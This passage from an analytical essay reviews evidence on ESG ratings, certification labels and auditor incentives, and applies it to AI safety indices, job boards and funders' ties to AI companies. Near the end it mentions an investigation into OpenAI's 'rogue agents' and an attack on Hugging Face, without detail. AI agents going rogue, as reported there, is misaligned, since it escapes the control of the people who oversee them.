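More recent work finds stronger price effects for other indices. Barontini and Gioja (2025), in *The market power of ESG index providers*, studied 11 MSCI ESG indices from 2011 to 2021. Companies that entered an index usually gained value and those that left lost it. Part of the effect soon reversed, but some remained after 30 trading days, especially for companies that had left. Funds that track these indices have to trade when the list changes, and trading volume duly jumped on the day of the change. Barontini and Gioja also reviewed 43 earlier event studies, of which 19 at least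 partly supported a reward for joining and a penalty for leaving, while 16 had mixed results. Three of their examples show how much the size of the effect varies:

| Index | Change in share price on joining | Change on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Stoxx Sustainability (Europe) | +0.03% | -0.05% |
| MSCI KLD 400 Social | +0.85% | -1.60% |
| Calvert Social | no measurable change | -1.5% |

In all three, leaving hurt a company more than joining had helped it. Investors may react more strongly to bad news, or may think a rater needs a better reason to remove a company than to add one.

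### Lighter penalties for bribery

Officials may also be more lenient with companies that have good ratings. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, and prosecutors settle nearly all cases by negotiation, which gives them a lot of discretion over the penalty. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) matched 131 settlements from 1989 to 2016 with ESG scores from the rater KLD. KLD scored companies on about 60 indicators, adding strengths and subtracting concerns. A company could earn a strength by consistently giving more than 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, which has no obvious bearing on how large its penalty for bribery should be.

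Among companies that earned similar revenue from their bribes, an ESG score one standard deviation higher than others in the same industry and year went with a penalty about 30% lower, or $6.6 million off the average of $22 million. But the better-rated companies might have committed milder offences in ways the case records don't show. Hong and colleagues therefore needed something that affects a company's ESG score but not the seriousness of its bribes, and chose the length of the legal code in its home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes for their population tend to have higher scores, and state law has little influence on what a foreign subsidiary does. Using only the part of the score that the legal code predicts, they estimated that a one standard deviation increase reduces the penalty by 65%, or $14.3 million.

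Hong and colleagues' own result implies a smaller reduction. The coefficient of -0.65 applies to the logarithm of the penalty relative to the bribe revenue, so an extra point multiplies the penalty by e^(-0.65), or about 0.52, which is a cut of 48%. The same correction turns the earlier 30% into 26%, and an alternative version of the second estimate gives 36%. The corrected figures are still rough, because there are so few cases and the method depends on state law having no other connection with penalties. States with longer codes also have higher earnings and pay their judges more, although the result held when Hong and colleagues allowed for this.

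Hong and colleagues suggest that a jury would look more kindly on a company with a good name, which strengthens its position in negotiations, and that prosecutors may also give it the benefit of the doubt. Companies seem to believe that a good name influences jurors. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cohen and Gurun, who found that firms facing a jury trial direct advertising and ESG activities to the area where jurors are likely to live. But well-rated companies may also cooperate more with investigators, in which case they would have earned some of the leniency. The study can't fully separate these explanations, though it found that well-rated companies were no more likely to report their own crimes.

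### Disagreement among raters and the Volkswagen case

Whether this good treatment is unearned depends on how much the ratings reveal about a company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters and found that they often disagreed about the same company. An earlier version of the paper found an average correlation of 0.61 among five raters, according to MIT Sloan, where Berg and Rigobon work. At that correlation, one rater's scores account for only about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in another's.

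Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to measurement, as when one rater judges a company's treatment of staff by turnover and another by lawsuits. Another 38% came from scope, since some raters consider topics that others leave out, and 6% came from the weights they give each topic. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if raters agreed on which topics to cover and how to weight them. The researchers also found a halo effect, in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave on particular topics.

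ESG ratings can still be informative when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) treat each score as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise, and argue that some signal remains once researchers correct for the noise. Averaging several raters' scores would cancel out much of the noise if the raters' errors were independent.

A new study casts doubt on that condition. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) summarises work by Berg and three co-authors, who reconstructed what MSCI's scores would have been under its published rules from 2014 to 2022. After MSCI's internal committees reviewed the scores, they clustered just short of the thresholds for a change in letter grade. The committees also made larger adjustments when a company's rating would otherwise have differed from a competitor's. The competitor later rewrote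 its historical scores, which let the researchers check whether both raters were simply reacting to the same facts. MSCI's adjustments matched the scores the competitor had originally published, so MSCI was probably watching the competitor.

Of 129,702 committee reassessments, 24.3% changed a company's letter grade, with 20,588 upgrades and 10,944 downgrades. The researchers think MSCI avoids changes partly because they force its clients to make expensive changes to their portfolios. A company can therefore keep a grade that its conduct no longer justifies, and investors who rely on the grade will not know.

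Volkswagen is the best-known case of a misleading good rating. In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named it the leader of the car industry. Days later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen left the index that October.

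The Volkswagen scandal shows a weakness of ratings that depend on questionnaires and company documents. The company could describe excellent environmental policies while its engineers cheated. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One scandal isn't enough to judge how often the index was wrong, and regulators with far more power had also missed the fraud for years.

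### Do bad marks improve conduct?

The best evidence in favour of raters comes from Chatterji and Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). It used an expansion in KLD's coverage that gave several hundred companies environmental ratings they had not asked for. Companies with poor ratings went on to reduce their toxic emissions more than those with better ratings or none. They made the largest cuts when improvement was cheap or when they had more to gain from it, as in heavily regulated industries. Better paperwork alone could not have produced this result, because the study measured emissions and not later ratings. The comparison with unrated companies is important because a company with unusually high emissions might well have improved anyway.

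Later studies of other ratings are less encouraging. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found no significant change in how companies managed environmental or social issues after MSCI upgraded or downgraded them. Companies improved their governance after a downgrade and let it slip after an upgrade. The decline after upgrades fits Vaintrob's fear that a company with a good reputation loses its reason to improve. But scores also tend to drift back towards normal after an unusually good or bad year, which could produce a similar pattern. The study's speculative explanation is that companies changed their governance because it was cheaper and less controversial than changing anything else.

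Specific criticism may do more than a summary grade to improve companies' behaviour. The same study discusses research by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies in an international sample improved their environmental and social practices after negative news coverage, and that the environmental effects were large. Managers can tell from a news story about a chemical spill what the public objects to, but a rating can fall from A to BBB because of any of 37 issues, or even because competitors improved.

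Companies can also learn what raters reward. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* found that after Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight in its formula, companies' scores on it tended to improve, but the improvements looked cosmetic. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) distinguishes disclosure, which is how much a company reports about its practices, from performance, which is what those practices achieve. A rater who relies mainly on disclosures can easily mistake disclosure for performance.

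### Which findings apply to AI companies

Few investors have a formal reason to act on an AI safety grade. Some funds have to sell a company's shares if its ESG rating falls too far, but no comparable group of investors has to follow the AI Safety Index. A poor safety grade is therefore unlikely to move a company's share price the way an MSCI rating might. The price studies also suggest that a single label adds little to what investors already know about a very famous company.

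Business customers and job-seekers are more like the savers who used Morningstar. They compare a few options and can easily choose another. Savers responded mainly to the top and bottom categories, which suggests that Anthropic's first place and the three F grades will have more influence than the Cs and Ds in between. Morningstar's top category was also based on rank, but it was labelled "High", while the Future of Life Institute gives its top company a C+. A customer who notices that grade has much less reason to be impressed. The Morningstar data can't show whether people respond to a rank when the grade beside it is poor, but an experiment could, by showing some people only the ranks from the July index and others only the grades.

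A job board is more like an index than a rating, because a company is either listed or not. In several studies, investors did not react when companies joined an index but punished those that left. If job-seekers react similarly, 80,000 Hours would have sent a much stronger message by removing OpenAI, as Raemon asked, than it sent by listing it. The stronger message would also have made removal harder to justify over one bad team or one broken promise.

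The bribery study may be the most worrying for AI, since the companies in it were also mostly large and officials settled their cases in private. An AI company under investigation after an accident could cite its first place in a safety index, just as a company accused of bribery might mention its gifts to charity. This would be a weaker defence than a high KLD score, because prosecutors could read the rest of the index and find a reviewer calling the company's plans "entirely inadequate", whereas a fellowship or a job listing comes with no such criticism.

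Like ESG raters, AI raters take companies' reports on trust, so they could miss a deception such as Volkswagen's, which only an outside test revealed. They may also be prone to the halo effect that Berg and colleagues found. Anthropic had the highest or joint-highest grade in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, but outsiders can't tell from the published averages whether it is better at everything or whether a good general impression raised some of its grades.

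Chatterji and Toffel's method would be hard to repeat for AI, because there are few frontier companies and raters already cover nearly all of them. If their finding carries over, companies with poor grades would probably make the cheap improvements first, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. Meta's rise in the rankings may be an example. It costs far more to delay a profitable model until the company can show that the model is safe. Grades alone are therefore least likely to bring about change in existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F.

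## Whether certification labels pick out better companies

KLD and the Future of Life Institute grade companies whether or not the companies want to be graded, but certifiers usually wait for companies to apply. A company that passes may display a label, such as a seal or logo, under licence for as long as it pays its fees and follows the rules. The public seldom hears about companies that fail.

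A label carries less information than a rating, because a company that barely passed displays the same logo as one that passed easily. A company without the logo may have failed or may never have applied. But labels are much better suited to advertising, because a company that barely passed can display one without revealing its score, and few companies would print a C+ on their packaging.

### How a lax label attracts careless companies

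Companies choose whether to apply for certification, so a lax label tends to attract those that most need to look trustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers face the same problem, because people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy insurance.

Suppose a label is worth $100,000 a year to a careful company, whose customers already trust it, and $300,000 to a careless one, whose customers have doubts. To get the label, either company only has to fill in a form and pay a fee, at a total cost of $50,000. Both apply, so buyers can't use the label to tell them apart. Some buyers notice this and start ignoring the label, which cuts its value to each company by 60%. It is now worth $40,000 to the careful company, which drops it, and $120,000 to the careless one, which keeps it, so only the worse company still has the label.

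A strict test reverses this, as the harder diploma did in Spence's model. If passing cost the careful company $90,000 and the careless one $500,000, and the label were still worth its original value, only the careful company would apply.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, suggests that lax labels survive because some buyers are slow to learn that a label is lax and others never do. If all buyers understood this, the label would soon be worthless and nobody would pay for it. A certifier can build a good name with trustworthy early members, and less trustworthy companies can then profit from that name for years.

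### Privacy seals on websites

Edelman tested this theory on TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices and let certified sites display its seal on registration and checkout pages. He looked up how SiteAdvisor, a security company, had rated about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman did the same for BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter rules.

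His counts make it possible to calculate a real likelihood ratio, which nobody can yet do for endorsements of AI companies.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those certified | Untrustworthy sites among the rest | Likelihood ratio for the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% | 2.4 |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. Nearly 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, but a well-informed visitor should still have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it. BBBOnLine's seal seems to have been a good sign. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, when about seven would be expected, but with so few sites the difference was not statistically significant.

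Sites that seek a privacy seal tend to collect data or offer downloads, which gives them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the gap for TRUSTe was smaller but still significant. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that, of the four dubious members Edelman had named, one was on its customer list by mistake and two were no longer in the programme. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

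TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't forbid spyware or limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood its users with junk mail without breaking the rules. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Some of the harm therefore came from visitors misunderstanding what the seal covered, and enforcing the same rules more strictly would not have prevented it.

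Enforcement was weak too. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Edelman also found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later conduct, but the trend is what one would expect if a good reputation attracts companies that haven't earned it.

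### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who thought well of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it. But the codes set no targets for pollution, members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

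*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the government's register of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity, then calculated whether each facility emitted more than expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved no faster. They appeared to improve more slowly in some of the models, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace.

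The study is weak evidence of adverse selection, although people often cite it as an example. Most members had not applied for a green label, because they already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the programme. Dirty companies may have joined the association for other reasons, such as its lobbying. King and Lenox found little sign that companies joining later were dirtier than existing members. The study is better evidence of moral hazard, in which a company signs up and then makes less effort because nobody is checking. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

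The association later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now needed outside verification of their security. According to a federal report cited in King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), his research with Lenox played a direct role in the reform, which would mean that criticism of the label did more good than the label had done until then.

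### A certificate for good management

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To earn the certificate, a facility has to review its environmental practices, make a plan, put particular people in charge and have a procedure for correcting problems. It doesn't have to pollute less than its competitors or show that it breaks the law less often than before. Outside auditors normally check the system, and they return every year. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

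Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied how well 3,709 American facilities complied with clean-air law, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of the law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. On simple averages, the gap was only 1.1 points, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the accuracy of a statistical correction for which facilities chose to apply.

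A companion study by the same two researchers, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), compared pollution at more than 3,000 facilities. Those with the certificate reduced their emissions more than those without it, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several studies that found no link between the certificate and environmental performance.

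The certificate did not pick out facilities that already had clean records. Facilities that had always obeyed the law in 1995 and 1996 had about a 1% chance of joining, as did those that had broken it throughout. For those in breach about half the time, the chance was 1.8%. But the certificate was probably a sign that a facility was now better managed than it would otherwise have been.

Even a heavy polluter had good reason to apply. According to Nemati and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency would reduce the penalty for a violation if the facility had an active management system at the time. Well-rated companies seemed to receive similar leniency in bribery cases, but the agency had announced its leniency as a policy.

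### Shoppers and Fair Trade coffee

Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers have to take on trust even after using the product. Whether a coffee farmer got a fair price is one example, and a company's willingness to hold back a dangerous AI model is another.

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested how much shoppers value a Fair Trade label. In 26 American supermarkets, the bulk bins of two popular Fair Trade coffees carried a Fair Trade label for four weeks and a dummy label showing only the supplier's brand for another four, in random order. Sales of the coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

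In a second experiment, they raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30%. In *Socially Conscious Consumer*, Hainmueller and Hiscox found a similar split in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair working conditions raised sales of a more expensive women's garment by 14% but had no visible effect on sales of cheaper ones. Ethical labels seem to work best on customers who aren't looking for the lowest price, and businesses choosing an AI supplier for sensitive work may be among them.

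The dummy label shows that shoppers were responding to the words "Fair Trade" and not just to a bright sticker. But Hainmueller and colleagues did not test whether shoppers cared who awarded the label or how strictly it was awarded. They also noted that research on whether Fair Trade helped farmers had produced only crude assessments. Shoppers may have been right that it helped, but their purchases are not evidence that it did. Likewise, the higher trust that people gave to labelled AI products in experiments is not evidence that those products deserved it.

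### Why Dr. Bronner's gave up its B Corp certificate

The non-profit B Lab awards B Corp certification for a whole company's social and environmental conduct. For years a company needed 80 points out of 200 in an assessment of its governance and its treatment of workers, communities, the environment and customers. Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes* explains that companies did not need a minimum score in any one area. A company could therefore make up for a poor environmental score by doing well on staff benefits.

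The pass mark was not especially low, since the median company that completed the assessment scored 50.9. But Nestlé's coffee company, Nespresso, passed with 84 points in 2022, two years after facing accusations that some of its suppliers in Guatemala employed young children. According to the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*, Nespresso replied that it did not tolerate child labour and would act immediately. More than 30 B Corps and business groups signed an open letter against Nespresso's certification. They accused B Lab of greenwashing by letting multinationals "do the bare minimum", according to the Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023).

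The soap maker Dr. Bronner's signed the letter. It had 206.7 points, the highest score B Lab had ever given, yet it carried the same certification logo as Nespresso. In February 2025 Dr. Bronner's (2025) announced that it would not renew its certificate. It said that sharing a logo with large multinationals that had a history of environmental and labour problems was unacceptable. It had wanted B Lab to require such companies to get independent certification for all their major supply chains. Much of the harm a food company does happens on the farms it buys from, so good conduct at its head office is weak evidence of good conduct overall.

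Adverse selection would begin with the departure of a company like Dr. Bronner's, whose reputation doesn't depend on the label. But the process has gone no further. The number of B Corps rose from about 7,800 in late 2023 to almost 10,000 in 2025, and one resignation doesn't show that the average member has become worse. Dr. Bronner's also got publicity for leaving, which made the decision easier.

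B Lab published new standards in April 2025. Companies now have to meet requirements in each of seven areas, so strong areas can no longer make up for weak ones, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025). The new process also requires outside verification, according to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification*. The resignation can't have prompted the changes, because B Lab had started consulting on them in December 2020, but the long wait for them was one reason for the resignation. A European Union law on green claims, with a September 2026 deadline, gave B Lab another reason to tighten its rules.

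The same reform would make a great difference to a safety label for AI companies. Suppose the Future of Life Institute turned its July 2026 grades into a certificate and set the pass mark at C. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all pass on their overall grades, but no company would pass if the certificate required a C in every domain, because none got more than a D+ for existential safety.

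### Entry, checking and expulsion

A certifier can keep out careless companies with a demanding entry test, catch them later through outside checks, or expel them when they break the rules. There is evidence about members' conduct for four labels, which differ most in who did the checking.

| Label | What members had to do | Who checked | How members compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | describe and follow a privacy policy | mostly the members themselves | worse |
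| Responsible Care in the 1990s | adopt codes and set their own targets | the members themselves | dirtier, and no faster to improve |
| BBBOnLine privacy | follow about three dozen rules and have a good complaints record | the certifier | slightly better, but perhaps by chance |
| ISO 14001 | run an environmental management system | usually outside auditors, every year | better compliance and larger cuts in pollution, though studies disagree |

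Responsible Care and ISO 14001 make the most useful comparison. Both set requirements for management practices rather than results, and neither had much power to punish members. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better, and managers and regulators they interviewed thought so too. This is plausible, but the two programmes also covered different industries and researchers measured different things in each, so the comparison can't prove that audits made the difference.

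Expulsion is hard to study because it is rare. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, where an association of power companies inspects its own members. The association twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members had good reason to listen to the association's inspectors because the regulator could close their plants. The strongest penalty available to the Chemical Manufacturers Association was expulsion, which it never used.

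Strict certification also limits how many applicants a certifier can handle. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the scheme to new ones. A certifier of frontier AI companies would have perhaps a dozen to examine, so it could examine each much more closely than anyone can examine thousands of websites.

AI safety organisations don't run certification schemes, but the same three tests apply to them. The AI Safety Index avoids adverse selection almost entirely, because companies can't stay out of it by not applying. A job board is more exposed to it, because its editors rely on vacancies that the companies create and describe. 80,000 Hours has a demanding entry test for roles but none for employers, and it did not remove OpenAI when Raemon asked. MATS likewise vets mentors but not the companies they work for.

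### What ISO 42001 certifies

AI companies can already get a certificate much like ISO 14001 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and keep correcting its procedures. Outside auditors check that it does so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold it for some of their AI services.

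The certificate endorses only the company's management system, and only in the parts of the business that the company has put forward. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Auditors check whether the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but they don't test the models or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could assess a serious risk, record it properly, decide to accept it and keep its certificate. The standard also doesn't require a company to delay a release that its competitors are about to match.

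A business that buys a certified AI service still learns that somebody is responsible for it and that an outsider has looked at the paperwork. If the better results for ISO 14001 carry over, the audits may also make the company somewhat more orderly. But the certificate is poor evidence that a frontier company takes catastrophic risks seriously. William Glasser of the Environmental Protection Agency told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million on getting certified under ISO 14001. A similar sum would be about equally trivial for careful and careless frontier AI companies, so the certificate fails Spence's test. Its likelihood ratio for the claim that a company would hold back a dangerous model is probably close to 1.

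ISO 14001 also had the support of enforced regulation, which ISO 42001 mostly lacks. The facilities Potoski and Prakash studied were subject to the Clean Air Act, and certification seems to have helped them obey it. Inspectors visited them about once a year on average, and facilities with more inspections were more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash did not claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker. A management system can help an AI company follow its own rules, but where the law doesn't limit the risks it may take, the company can make those rules as loose as it likes.

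## Money and personal ties between endorsers and AI companies

A company that wants an ISO 14001 certificate chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. AI safety organisations are tied less directly to the companies they endorse. Their donors may own shares in those companies, and their staff may have friends there or hope to work there.

### Influence without bribery

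METR tests some models before release, but only because companies choose to let it. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that an evaluator could lose this access over critical findings. Staff will know this even if no company ever threatens them. MATS could also lose some of its unpaid mentors if it fell out with the companies that employ them.

Staff at endorsing organisations may also be judging a future employer. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier companies for the same researchers while pay at those companies rises sharply. A researcher who might want such a job later has a reason not to antagonise those companies.

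Owning shares in an AI company can also bias people towards it. One forum commenter said they decided not to invest in Anthropic partly because they might become biased in its favour "in my thoughts and speech".

A shared funder can affect endorsements without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a donor admires a particular company and gives mostly to organisations that admire it too. Those organisations hire more people and publish more, while the company's critics struggle to pay their staff. The public then hears more praise for the company than it otherwise would, even though everyone may be sincere.

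### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping measurements.

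*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random and paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

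Near the end of the experiment, the engineers took measurements at plants under both systems. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, the range in which an auditor might place an invented figure.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms taking part. Earlier research had suggested that auditors deeply involved with a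 client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, but in Gujarat much of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed.

Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

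The changes were all introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much difference payment alone made. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another, since a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. An endorser that refuses money from AI companies has adopted only part of the Gujarat system. The Future of Life Institute has no engineers who can turn up unannounced and repeat a company's safety tests.

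### Ratings for clients and sister companies

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but companies can still influence ESG raters through the raters' owners. In 2019 Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG-rating business of RobecoSAM. Both buyers earn most of their revenue from credit ratings, which companies pay for when they borrow, so the ESG raters now had owners with a financial reason to please companies.

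*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) analysed more than 25,000 ratings from before and after the takeovers. The ESG ratings of existing credit-rating clients rose by about 17% of a standard deviation relative to those of other companies. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would lift a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The rise was larger for companies that gave Moody's or S&P more business, and smaller for those with transparent ESG disclosures, perhaps because outsiders could more easily spot an inflated rating.

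The ratings seem to have become worse at predicting later ESG news about the companies. They should have become better if the explanation were innocent, with Moody's and S&P knowing their clients well and passing on useful information. Li and colleagues did not establish how the bias arose, but they suggest that a parent company could give explicit orders, or that its "tone at the top" could encourage staff to please clients.

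Shared owners seem to have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies with which they shared a large shareholder. When a change in an agency's ownership created such a link, its rating of the company rose, while other agencies' ratings stayed the same. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the rise to owners passing on favourable but unimportant information.

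This is closer to the situation in AI safety, where one person may fund an endorser and own part of a company it endorses. But a large shareholder can put far more pressure on a rater than most donors can on a charity, particularly one with an endowment.

### Anthropic's early investors

Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the largest funders of effective altruist causes, were early investors in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested $500 million, but Fortune (2025) reports that its stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers, so it no longer matters here.

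Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and has been on its board ever since. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. His investment is not in dispute, but the article gets one of its charitable-giving totals badly wrong, so its details need checking. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

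Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is one of five directors of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The institute's *Finances* page discloses that Tallinn has donated and takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It does not mention his investment in Anthropic, which is more relevant to readers of the index.

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. This removes most of the worry that they would profit personally. But if the returns pay for charitable work, the couple will have more to give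 away when Anthropic does well.

Coefficient Giving funds MATS and gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute depends much less on Coefficient. It has received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page, or $1 million from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to Coacci. It spent $46 million in 2025 alone.

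Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had close ties to OpenAI before Anthropic existed. In 2017 it gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million, and the grant came with a board seat, which Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky held until 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic himself. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient's grants.

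*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a broader survey, suggests that such overlaps are common. It traced the funding behind 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about their models' abilities and risks. Companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and in some cases a developer had helped fund an organisation that evaluated it.

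### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

These ties may soon involve much more money. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that other employees had promised shares, which the company would match. In covering Anthropic's October filing to go public, Fortune described the founders' pledge as 80% of their equity and said they could give it away without losing voting control.

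In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges by Anthropic's founders would be worth $37.8 billion if the company were valued at $380 billion. That is more than five times the $7 billion Coefficient has given away so far. Much of the pledged money may go to causes such as malaria prevention, and the founders have not named the recipients.

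Karnofsky led work on the version of Anthropic's safety framework that requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A donation wouldn't give these reviewers shares in the company, but those hoping for another one could lose it by writing a harsh report.

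Some critics think Anthropic's interests already influence grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves those interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, because Coefficient could have had other reasons. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

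TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the separate problem that if shares in AI companies fund independent scrutiny, a fall in their value would shrink the budget for checking those companies. The fall might also make the companies more willing to cut corners, so scrutiny could become scarce when it was most useful.

### Rules on money and conflicts of interest

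Transformer and the Future of Life Institute describe a variety of rules on donations:

| Organisation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's company |
| METR | refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
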